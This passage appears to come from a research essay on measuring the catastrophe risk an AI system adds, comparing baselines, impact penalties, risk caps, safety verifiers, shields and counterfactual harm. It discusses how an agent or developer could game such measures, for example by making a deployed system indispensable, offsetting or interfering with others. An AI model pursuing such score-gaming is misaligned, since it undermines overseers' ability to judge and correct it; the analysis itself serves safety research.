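Krakovna shared the worry about manipulation but doubted the other half of the dilemma. She argued that keeping people from acting is a very large effect, so a penalty that covered human reactions might teach the agent to avoid undue influence. She thought the real choice was between discouraging manipulation, as the plain inaction baseline does, and discouraging offsetting, as the stepwise baseline does. Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without also creating a strong incentive to offset.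 Krakovna's own asteroid example illustrates the difficulty. If an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, everything people do afterwards deviates from the inaction baseline, in which they are dead.

The disagreement is partly about values. A person who breaks a vase at gunpoint and one who breaks it for reasons of their own may both be responding to something the agent did. Turner doubted that any method could tell these cases apart without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

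Measuring the catastrophe probability an AI system adds doesn't require deciding who is responsible. If someone starts a war after talking to a chatbot, the war counts equally whether the chatbot persuaded them or they misread an honest answer. But people's reactions can also change what would happen if the system stopped, and this problem affects a measure of added probability as much as it affects an impact penalty.

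### Dependence on a deployed system

Return to the program that balances the grid. Nobody has to manipulate anyone for the operator to become dependent on it. The program works, so engineers retire and the operator closes the manual control room. The example that follows is an inference from the arguments above, applied to a probability, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic grid failure in the coming year is as follows:

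| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the running program |
|---|---|---|
| The program is running | 2% | |
| The operator never deployed it | 1% | +1 point |
| The operator switches it off tonight, after ten years | 5% | −3 points |

The program adds 1 percentage point of risk compared with a world where the operator never deployed it, but appears to remove 3 compared with switching it off tonight. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. An operator elsewhere who is considering installing the same program should use the first figure. The operator who already has it should use the second, and so should not switch it off tonight.

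It would be a mistake to quote the −3 as evidence that the program is safe, because the score would look even better if the operator lost its last engineers. If that raised the chance of catastrophe after a shutdown to 10%, the program would appear to remove 8 points of risk, although the risk while it runs would still be 2%. A developer or program judged by this comparison would gain by making the program harder to replace. This is the same problem as the locked wheels on a larger scale, since the score improves because the alternative got worse.

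Inaction rollouts would detect the dependence as it grew. Suppose that on every day of the ten years, someone had compared stopping the program at once with running it for one more day and then stopping. Each extra day makes the eventual shutdown slightly more dangerous, and the daily increases add up to the whole rise from 1% to 5%, or 4 points. This total measures how much harm a shutdown would now do, which is what Turner wanted a penalty to reflect. It differs from the program's added risk while it runs, which is still 1 point.

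"Switched off" can also mean more than one thing. If the operator spent two years retraining engineers before a shutdown, the chance of catastrophe without the program might fall to 1.2%. By that baseline, the running program adds 0.8 percentage points of risk, and it seemed beneficial mostly because it was being compared with an abrupt shutdown.

### Comparing with something other than inaction

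Because doing nothing can be unsafe or hard to define, researchers have proposed other baselines. For tasks like driving, Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe. With a careful driver as the baseline, an agent is penalized 1 point for spilling the coffee at the bend, 100 for crashing and nothing for steering smoothly, which is the ranking a designer would want. But somebody has to write the safe policy, which takes time and isn't always possible. Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

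Another option is to compare what the agent does with what people expected it to do. Ordinary driving then has almost no impact, while falling asleep at the wheel has a lot. But expectations are hard to collect, and people often don't have definite ones. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may feel a moment later that they should have expected it.

In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested using a weaker agent as the baseline. A designer would train a "dumber" policy and use it in place of the no-op at each step, so that the baseline reflects what normally happens. The penalized agent would then improve on the weak one. This would keep the car on the road, but the weak agent's faults would become part of the standard. If the weak agent spills coffee at every bend, a stronger agent can too without doing worse than the baseline.

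Marklund and colleagues review several more candidates, including one from Vanessa Kosoy. In 2021 she considered agents that can hand any decision over to a human, and her baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. In the car, this means comparing the agent with a human driver, which works as long as the human is awake and still knows how to drive. At the grid operator, ten years of automation have eroded the human skills this baseline depends on.

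Researchers who test game-playing agents often compare them with random actions. Marklund and colleagues reject this baseline because the effects of random actions depend on the environment. In the computer game Minecraft, an agent that presses random keys would leave a human-built city almost untouched, so its score would be close to that of no agent. Random steering in a moving car would be disastrous. They also discuss a definition of reward hacking that lets the designer choose any reference policy. If the chosen policy is good, an agent can fall short of it and still do more good than harm. A single reference point also gives no scale for telling a small shortfall from a huge one.

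Their own baseline is the world without the agent. In the Minecraft example, that is the city the human would have gone on to build alone. This baseline avoids several of the problems in this section. Nothing the agent does after deployment can change it, whether the agent locks its wheels, builds a subagent or makes itself indispensable. The probabilities are also the designer's, so the agent can't improve its score by adjusting its own beliefs. For the grid program, the corresponding comparison is the one with 1%.

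This baseline requires knowledge of a world that nobody observes. On the day of installation, the operator can estimate the 1% from its own recent records. Ten years later, it has to guess how many engineers it would have kept, how well they would have handled a grid that has since changed, and whether it would have bought a different program instead.

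## Added catastrophe probability computed from each baseline

The grid operator can never observe what would have happened without the program, so its 1% will always be an estimate. A regulator could still limit how much risk the program adds to that 1%, provided somebody can check before the program runs that it will stay within the limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a check would require.

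### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI refers to AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of catastrophe, to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the system passes if the verifier shows that this number lies in a permitted range.

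Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A level 9 verifier proves that the true probability of failure is no higher than a stated figure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing ranks much lower because testers can miss failures. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

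The proof is only as reliable as the world model, which for most catastrophes would have to cover people and economies. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For rare catastrophes, this allowance for error can exceed the risk limit itself. With ε at 1 in 100,000, the chance that the model goes wrong somewhere in 100 steps is about 0.1%, twice a limit of 0.05%.

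### Capping the total or the added part

Write C for a catastrophe by a fixed date. A specification can cap the total risk,

P(C | the system runs) ≤ cap

or only the part that the system adds,

P(C | the system runs) − P(C | baseline) ≤ cap

The added catastrophe probability is the left-hand side of the second condition. Many AI developers use the term marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes risk models for misuse that separate the harm people would do without AI from the additional harm AI enables.

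Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for capping added risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals say that the risk of a reactor accident promptly killing an average person living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. The goals are a policy statement, not a regulation, but they have influenced regulatory decisions. If a regulator applied the same ratio to AI in a world with a 0.30% background risk of catastrophe, a system could add at most 0.0003 percentage points, or 3 in a million.

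A cap on added risk compares two worlds, and a reward function typically cannot express that comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a safety specification can include such counterfactual questions. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for Markov decision processes, verifying the comparison need not be much harder than verifying a single probability. Once the policies are fixed, a program can calculate each probability separately on the same model and then compare them. The paper gives algorithms for many such comparisons, often with running times that grow only moderately with the size of the problem. Its examples are small and fully known, such as a protocol for passing tokens around a ring of computers.

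The world model also has to predict what happens without the system. In the formal definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, it predicts what follows from each action, but an absent system takes no actions. Modeling the system as idle is not the same as modeling its absence, so a verifier of added risk would need separate probabilities for the world without the system, like those of Marklund and colleagues.

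### Audits and penalties

In the gridworld experiments, the agent tried to make its penalty as small as possible. An auditor with a cap only asks whether the number is low enough. Suppose an agent can choose between three plans, with added risk in percentage points:

| Plan | Task reward | Added risk | Reward minus a penalty of 100 per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.08 | 42 |
| B | 49 | 0.04 | 45 |
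| C | 48 | 0.01 | 47 |

With the penalty, the agent chooses plan C. With a cap of 0.10 and no penalty, all three plans pass and the agent chooses A. If plan C's figure is low only because the baseline is faulty and the plan blocks someone else's project, the penalty leads the agent to interfere, while the cap gives it no reason to. For much the same reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is less pressure to optimise further.

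The advantage disappears when the cap is tight. At a cap of 0.05, plan A fails and the agent chooses B, as it would with a penalty of 30 per percentage point. At 0.02, only plan C passes, so the agent interferes just as it did under the penalty. An audit also works somewhat like a penalty if a developer retrains a system until it passes, or if a lower figure earns the developer a lower insurance premium. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the stand-in. A faulty baseline therefore does the least harm when systems pass easily and nobody gains from a better score.

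### Comparing with the risk at launch

The wrong baseline can give an auditor a wrong answer even if nobody optimises the auditor's figure. The initial state is an awkward baseline for a probability, because the probability of catastrophe is undefined until someone specifies what happens next. The nearest equivalent to the initial state is the risk on the day of launch.

Suppose that when a system launches, the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is 0.10%. A few years later, international tensions have raised the yearly chance to 0.30% without the system and 0.35% with it. The added risk is then

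initial state: 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 percentage points
inaction: 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 percentage points

The comparison with launch attributes 0.20 of added catastrophe probability to the system, although the system did not cause it. Under a cap of 0.10, the system would fail the audit because of conflicts between other people.

The initial-state baseline can also understate added risk. Suppose the risk was 0.30% at launch, and better diplomacy has since lowered it to 0.15% with the system but would have lowered it to 0.10% without it. Under the initial-state baseline, the system has added −0.15 percentage points and appears to have halved the risk. Under the inaction baseline, it has added 0.05 points, making the present risk 50% higher than it would otherwise be. Understating added risk is worse for safety than overstating it because a dangerous system can pass, possibly by a wide margin.

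A penalty on absolute change would penalize the system by 0.15 points for the diplomats' success, giving it a reason to obstruct them, while the signed figure credits it for their work.

A forecast for the later year, made at launch, would help only to the extent that the forecaster predicted the change. If the forecaster assumed that nobody would ever deploy the system, the forecast would be an early estimate of the inaction baseline, which the auditor should update as the rest of the world changes.

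### Adding up the steps

The stepwise baseline compares each action with stopping just before it. For a probability, these stepwise differences add up to the difference from the inaction baseline. The derivation below follows from the definitions, and its numbers are invented.

Let h_k be the probability of a catastrophe by a fixed date if the system acts for k steps and then stops. If it never acts, the probability is h_0. The stepwise baseline with an inaction rollout assigns step k a risk of h_k − h_(k−1), the difference between stopping after the step and stopping before it. Over n steps, the total is

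(h_1 − h_0) + (h_2 − h_1) + … + (h_n − h_(n−1)) = h_n − h_0

The intermediate terms each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the risk with all n steps minus the risk with none, which is the inaction difference.

Suppose the system takes three steps, and the probability of catastrophe starts at 1.00% and is 1.30%, 1.10% and 1.25% after the successive steps. The second step lowers the risk because the system repairs a fault it introduced in the first.

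| Step | Risk if the system stops before it | Risk if it stops after it | Signed change | Increases only | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.30% | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.30% | 1.10% | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.10% | 1.25% | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | +0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Only the signed total matches the difference from the inaction baseline, which is 1.25 − 1.00 = 0.25 points. A total that includes only increases leaves out the repair, and a total of absolute changes counts the repair as added risk.

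If the system skipped the repair, the probabilities would be 1.00%, 1.30%, 1.30% and 1.45%, and all three totals would be 0.45. Skipping the repair makes no difference to the total when only increases count, and lowers it by 0.20 points when absolute changes count. With signed changes, the repair lowers the total from 0.45 to 0.25. The agent that left the front door open to the wind faced the same choice, and it had no reason to close the door because the penalty dropped the signs. The stepwise comparison causes no problem here if the penalty keeps them.

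Discounting also prevents the terms from cancelling. If a system raises the risk by 0.30 points and removes the increase 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the later change to 0.11 points, so the changes sum to 0.19 even though the net effect is zero. If the system instead lowers the risk first and restores it 100 steps later, the sum is -0.19. A sum of changes in catastrophe probability should therefore give every step the same weight.

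The identity also reconciles the figures for the grid program. The daily stepwise changes added up to +4 points because each was calculated as if the program would then stop. To get the added risk of a program that keeps running, the operator has to add the difference in risk between running and stopping now, −3 points. The total is +1 point, which matches the direct comparison with never deploying the program.

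Added catastrophe probability is a net figure, so it does not show how much risk a system causes if the system also prevents some catastrophes. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a method for deciding whom to treat, for example with a drug, while limiting the probability that treatment leaves a person worse off. This harm rate counts the people whom treatment harms without subtracting those it helps. If a system raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.30% to 0.35%, it could be causing 0.05 percentage points of new risk and preventing none, or causing 0.20 and preventing 0.15. The added probability is 0.05 points in both cases. Whether the prevented risk should count in the system's favour is a separate question.

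### Remembering earlier steps

Keeping the signs doesn't help if an auditor checks each step without accounting for earlier ones. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, which are programs that replace an agent's action when it looks too dangerous. In one example, the total probability of disaster may not exceed 20%, and always taking the safest action carries a 10% chance of disaster. At each of two steps, the agent can instead take a riskier action that has a 10% chance of causing disaster immediately.

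If the agent takes the riskier action once, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, which is within the limit. At the second step, the same calculation again gives 19% from that point on. A shield that looks only at the current state could therefore allow both actions, but the chance of disaster for an agent that takes both is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 27.1%

Heck and colleagues describe a shield that keeps a running total of added risk. At each step, it takes the chosen action's risk minus the safest action's risk, multiplies the difference by the probability of reaching that step, and adds the result to the total. The budget is 10 points, which is 20 minus the unavoidable 10. The first risky action uses 9 points. The second would use 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and bring the total to 17.1, which is 27.1 minus the unavoidable 10, so the shield blocks it.

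This is the summation identity with a different baseline. The shield compares each action with the safest one available, whereas the stepwise inaction baseline compares it with stopping. No action is safer than the safest, so none of the differences can be negative and no sign information can be lost. The shield's baseline also works well for the open door. Opening the door adds no risk while the agent can still close it, and the added risk is counted when the agent walks away. But the safest available action might be to prevent somebody else's catastrophe, and this baseline would then count a system's failure to intervene as added risk.

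A running total along one course of events can also miss risks that the system would have taken in another. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a button that causes disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy of pressing the button only in the first room meets the limit, but a policy of pressing it in both rooms exceeds it. When the agent reaches for the button in the first room, a shield can't distinguish between these policies. Heck and colleagues use a decision problem of this form to prove that no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy. An auditor who examines the whole policy in advance avoids the problem, because h_k is an average over everything that might happen.

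### A cap below the background risk

A cap on total risk needs no counterfactual, so it avoids the choice of baseline. It can still create an incentive to interfere. Suppose a regulator sets the cap at 0.2% when the background risk is 0.3%. Even a pocket calculator would exceed the cap, because the risk in a world with the calculator is still 0.3%. To comply, a system has to remove at least 0.1 percentage points of the risk that other people create, or a third of it. If the system also adds 0.05 points, it has to remove at least 0.15, or half.

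Only systems that intervene in other people's affairs can meet the cap. Deploying nothing doesn't meet it, because the risk then stays at 0.3%. One system might lower the risk by developing vaccines and another by sabotaging a rival's laboratory, and both count equally under the cap if the reduction is the same. An agent trained to meet the cap would have an interference incentive in the formal sense, since even with no task it would do better by acting than by following its default policy.

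Under a cap on total risk, the same system can also pass or fail depending on what others do. If the background risk is 0.10%, a system that adds 0.05 percentage points brings the total to 0.15% and passes. If the background risk rises to 0.30%, the total is 0.35% and the system fails. The system would meet an added-risk cap of 0.05 percentage points in both cases, and so would the calculator.

Some AI systems are meant to change the state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues list, as one possible use, an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate, with a specification that requires a stable climate. A limit on the state of the world makes sense there because people have asked the system to change it. They also list a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification is about which orders it accepts, and nobody expects it to reduce the risk from laboratories that never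 place an order.

An added-risk cap is the better rule for a system with no such assignment. The regulator still has to track the total risk, since many systems can each add a little risk while staying under their own caps.

### Estimating a risk that nobody observes

To measure the difference between 0.30% and 0.35% by experiment, an auditor would have to observe about 200,000 worlds in each group for a year. This assumes the usual standards for a trial, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In practice, the estimates come from experts, from experiments on something easier to measure, and from tests of the AI models themselves.

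In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biosecurity experts gave a median forecast of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose by 1.2 percentage points, to 1.5%, on the assumption that language models had gained several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the forecast fell back close to the 0.3% baseline on the further assumption that frontier models were kept proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, and that sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The baseline was an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it included whatever help from AI the experts already expected, and the figure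 for a world without AI might have been lower.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the annual probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

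Such figures are very uncertain. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If one person estimated the risk with a system and another estimated it without, their estimates could easily differ by more than the risk the system adds.

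Part of this uncertainty cancels if both figures come from the same person or world model. Suppose an optimistic model gives 0.10% without the system and 0.15% with it, and a pessimistic model gives 0.30% and 0.35%. The background figures differ by a factor of three, but in both models the system adds 0.05 percentage points. An auditor who, to be careful, subtracted the lowest figure without the system from the highest figure with it would get 0.25 points. A verifier using several world models should subtract within each model first and then take the largest difference.

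Parry and colleagues also compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the three core tasks without the models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% without the models and 5.2% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

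The trial had a real control group, which no estimate of catastrophe can have, but it measured only laboratory skill. Estimating outbreak risk from that skill again required judgement. When asked to suppose that a later trial found a fivefold gain in skill from language models, the forecasters roughly doubled their median estimate of outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Newer models may well help more than those of 2025 did, and the old result doesn't show how much more.

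Researchers can measure rare model outputs more directly. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% by random sampling takes roughly a million samples. Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem of improving on random sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, worked best of the methods they tried on small models.

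*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this idea by changing the model instead of the inputs. It alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful outputs. It then samples from the unsafe version and weights each output by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If 20% of the samples are harmful and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce them, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The paper estimates probabilities of about that size with only 500 samples.

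*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples rare events inside the network. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment, but does not study how real queries might differ from test queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources. These results all describe what a model does given some distribution of inputs. An auditor would still have to estimate how often a harmful output leads to a catastrophe, and what the user would have done without the model.

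Some catastrophes are missing from every estimate because nobody has thought of them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main limitation of risk analysis for frontier AI. It proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. Omitting a catastrophe that is equally likely with and without the system lowers both totals by the same amount, so the estimate of added risk doesn't change. But if only the system makes a catastrophe possible, omitting it lowers the estimate by its full probability. An auditor's scenario writers should therefore concentrate on catastrophes that the system newly makes possible.

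### A guarantee about average losses

Overman and Bayati prove a guarantee that needs no world model, for the stepwise penalty they apply to language-model agents. It covers the average loss per action, where a loss is a number between 0 and 1 that somebody observes after the agent has acted. The method raises the penalty weight β when the loss is above a target α and lowers it when the loss is below. Let β₀ be the starting weight, β* a weight high enough that the agent always takes the cautious action, and η the size of the adjustments. After t + 1 actions,

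average loss ≤ α + ((β* − β₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose. Its second term shrinks as the agent takes more actions. In a text-based game with a target of 5%, agents committed violations on 6.2% of 100 steps. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess to the short run.

The bound is of little use for catastrophes. With a target of 0.05%, β* − β₀ = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the second term is 9/(t + 1), which falls to 0.05% only after 18,000 actions. Even in the long run, the bound permits one catastrophe, counted as a loss of 1, in every 2,000 actions. The method also becomes more cautious only after a loss has occurred. Overman and Bayati say that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophic events.

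The proof also assumes that the cautious action always has a loss of 0. This is reasonable if the loss counts only harm the agent causes and doing nothing is safe. The assumption fails if the loss counts every catastrophe in the world. Suppose each step lasts a year, the background risk is 0.3% and the target is 0.2%. An agent that took the cautious action every year would still miss the target, and the penalty weight would keep rising on average without making anyone safer.

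## Whether risks a system removes can pay for risks it creates

Added catastrophe probability can be negative, so a system gains nothing by restoring a danger it has removed, unlike the agent that let the rescued vase break. But a system that cuts the risk from 1.0% to 0.4% can then create up to 0.6 percentage points of new risk before its added probability rises above zero.

### Spending the tolerance

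Suppose the background risk is 1.0% and a regulator lets a system raise the total risk by up to 0.1 percentage points. A system that leaves the background risk alone can create only 0.1 points of risk, but one that cuts the background risk to 0.4% can create 0.7 points and still pass, because the total is then 1.1%, exactly the limit. Adding the risks ignores the tiny chance that both catastrophes happen. The total risk is slightly higher than before, and the system causes most of it.

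A penalty of 100 points per percentage point on the same signed figure would take 60 points off the system's score for an extra 0.6 percentage points of risk, whatever it had done about other dangers. The system would therefore turn down a plan that added this much risk and gained only 20 points. Under the cap, it could accept the plan with no loss of score once it had reduced other risks enough to stay within the limit. Caps looked safer than penalties when the problem was a faulty baseline, because they gave a system less reason to exploit the fault. Here the cap does worse, because it doesn't penalize risk below the limit.

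The cap also gives developers a reason to look for unrelated risks to remove. A developer whose system creates 0.7 points of risk could get it approved by adding a project that removes 0.6, such as a vaccine programme or the sabotage of a rival's laboratory. So an added-risk cap can reward interference too, though only for systems that create risk to offset.

At least one current safety proposal uses a net measure of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that only makes predictions and has a guardrail. The guardrail withholds an answer that would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if the system abstained. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so going from 1.0% to 1.1% raises them by about 0.096. If the risk starts at 1.0%, an answer that removes 0.6 percentage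 points and creates 0.7 raises it to 1.1%, as does an answer that only creates 0.1. A log-odds threshold of 0.1 would allow both. But if the guardrail compares each answer with abstaining at that moment, the benefit of an earlier answer is already in both figures, so risk removed can offset risk created only within a single answer.

### Equal averages

The proofs that an inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere applied only to deterministic worlds. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give an example of the problem that chance creates. An agent is in a room with a vase, and its default policy is to stay where it is. A visitor walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks the vase over. The researchers want the agent to leave the visitor alone when the visitor would knock the vase over, and not to break the vase itself when the visitor wouldn't.

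Now extend the example with an agent that stops the visitor whenever the vase is in danger, but breaks the vase itself in another 10% of cases:

| Runs out of 100 | If the agent does nothing | With this agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The visitor breaks the vase | The vase stays whole |
| 10 | The vase stays whole | The agent breaks the vase |
| 80 | The vase stays whole | The vase stays whole |

The vase breaks in 10% of runs either way, so comparing the probabilities shows no difference. But the agent has interfered with the visitor in ten runs and broken a safe vase in ten others.

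Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with the default policy in the same run. In a simulation, this means fixing the random seed, the number that determines every chance event, so that the visitor is equally clumsy in both worlds. An interference incentive exists if the default policy is not the best one for a given seed. The comparison detects this agent's incentive, but they say it is unclear how to make the comparison outside a simulation.

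The same-run comparison also brings back the problem with the weather. In the earlier example of 1,000 coastal towns, it would count about 90 towns as doomed by an agent walking across a room and another 90 as saved. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem but doesn't show the broken vases. Somebody could foresee or trace how the agent breaks the vases, but not how its walk affects the hurricanes, so an account of created risk has to include how each catastrophe comes about.

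### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) makes a similar comparison in medicine, between two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but according to the paper, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

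To measure the difference, they compare the value U of what happened to a patient with the value of what would have happened to the same patient under a default action:

harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))
benefit = the expected value of max(0, U(actual) − U(default))

Any single patient contributes to one of these or to neither. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives the ordinary difference in expected value between the action and the default. With no treatment as the default and U = 1 for survival, the treatments compare as follows:

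| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (lives, but would have died untreated) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Harm (dies, but would have lived untreated) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The figure of 0.1 assumes that the patients Treatment 2 killed were as likely as anyone else to recover on their own, in which case half of the 20% would have lived without it.

For catastrophes, let U be 0 if one happens and 1 if not. Harm is then the risk a system creates, benefit is the risk it removes, and added catastrophe probability is harm minus benefit. In the extended vase example, the agent creates 10 percentage points of risk to the vase and removes 10.

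Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise U − λ · harm, where λ is its harm aversion. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any λ above 0 favours Treatment 1. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on outcomes can fail to avoid needless harm after some change in the environment. Even if the agent is retrained, the objective can then favour an action that does more harm than an alternative and has no higher expected value.

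One of their examples shows how this differs from ordinary caution. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises expected return scales up by 20, and Alice may lose $2,000 where she would have lost $100. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it counts the market's fluctuations against itself as if it had caused them. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, which leaves Alice $10 better off however the market moves. The variance penalty resembles a cap on total risk, which also pushes a system to suppress dangers it did not create.

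Reducing harm can require giving up only a little benefit. Using a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. A developer might find similar trade-offs if it measured the risk a system creates separately from the risk it removes, since a net figure can't be used to locate them.

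### Choosing the reference action

The default action serves as a baseline, and whoever asks the question again chooses it. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to decisions made over several steps. They subtract from each outcome a penalty proportional to the harm rate, the share of people who do worse than they would have under a reference action. The designer can fix the reference action in advance or take it from an existing policy. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two time steps. Giving everyone surgery twice produces the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step it leaves two of the four worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication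 at the second step lowers the total to 29 and halves the average harm rate, from 1/2 to 1/4. Surgery at the second step gains 0.25 per patient at a harm rate of 1/2, so a penalty weight above 0.5 makes medication the better choice.

However, nobody can see both outcomes for the same patient, so nobody can calculate the harm rate from outcome data alone. Li and colleagues therefore assume a correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average, and outcomes under either option are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Their formula gives a harm rate of 36% if the outcomes are uncorrelated and 13% if the correlation is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of correlations.

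For catastrophes, the gap between the risk a system creates and the risk it adds overall can be even wider. Suppose an auditor knows only that the risk is 1.0% without a system and 1.1% with it. The created risk could be anything from 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. At the low end, the system prevents no catastrophes and causes a few. At the high end, it prevents every catastrophe that would have happened without it and causes others in worlds that would have been safe. To narrow the range, the auditor needs a model of how the system prevents and causes catastrophes, which is much more than they need to calculate the added probability.

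*Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique of the counterfactual approach, shows how such gaps affect a decision. In one example, trial data put the probability that a treatment harms a patient between 1/3 and 1/2, and all the other patients benefit. Treating is at least as good as not treating if harm counts the same as benefit, and worse if harm counts more than twice as much. For any weight in between, the data can't determine which option is better.

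### Omission and pre-emption

Philosophers have two standard objections to defining harm by what would otherwise have happened. The first is that this definition seems to count failures to help as harm. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, he seems to have harmed Robin, who would have been better off with the clubs. Measuring harm against a default action deals with this case, because Batman does no harm if keeping the clubs is the default. Likewise, if the default is a world without the system, an AI that forecasts the weather doesn't create the risk of an epidemic by failing to prevent one.

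Pre-emption, where a system causes a harm that something else was about to cause, is a harder case. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a camp of refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, so compared with doing nothing, the drone has harmed nobody. By the same reasoning, an AI system that started a war would create no risk if another war was about to break out.

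How much this matters for catastrophes depends on the background risk. If a system causes catastrophes at random in 0.7% of possible worlds and the background risk is 1.0%, one in a hundred of those catastrophes falls in a world that would have had one anyway, so the account leaves out 0.007 percentage points of the risk the system causes. It would leave out far more if the system were most dangerous during international crises, when other catastrophes are also most likely.

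Beckers and colleagues propose a definition of harm that covers pre-emption. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of well-being, and if taking that action instead of some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. One such fact is that the rebels never attacked, because the camp was already gone. If the rebels still don't attack and the drone doesn't bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. Under this definition, Batman still doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, as long as Robin had no reason to expect them. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would be higher and keeping the clubs would harm him.

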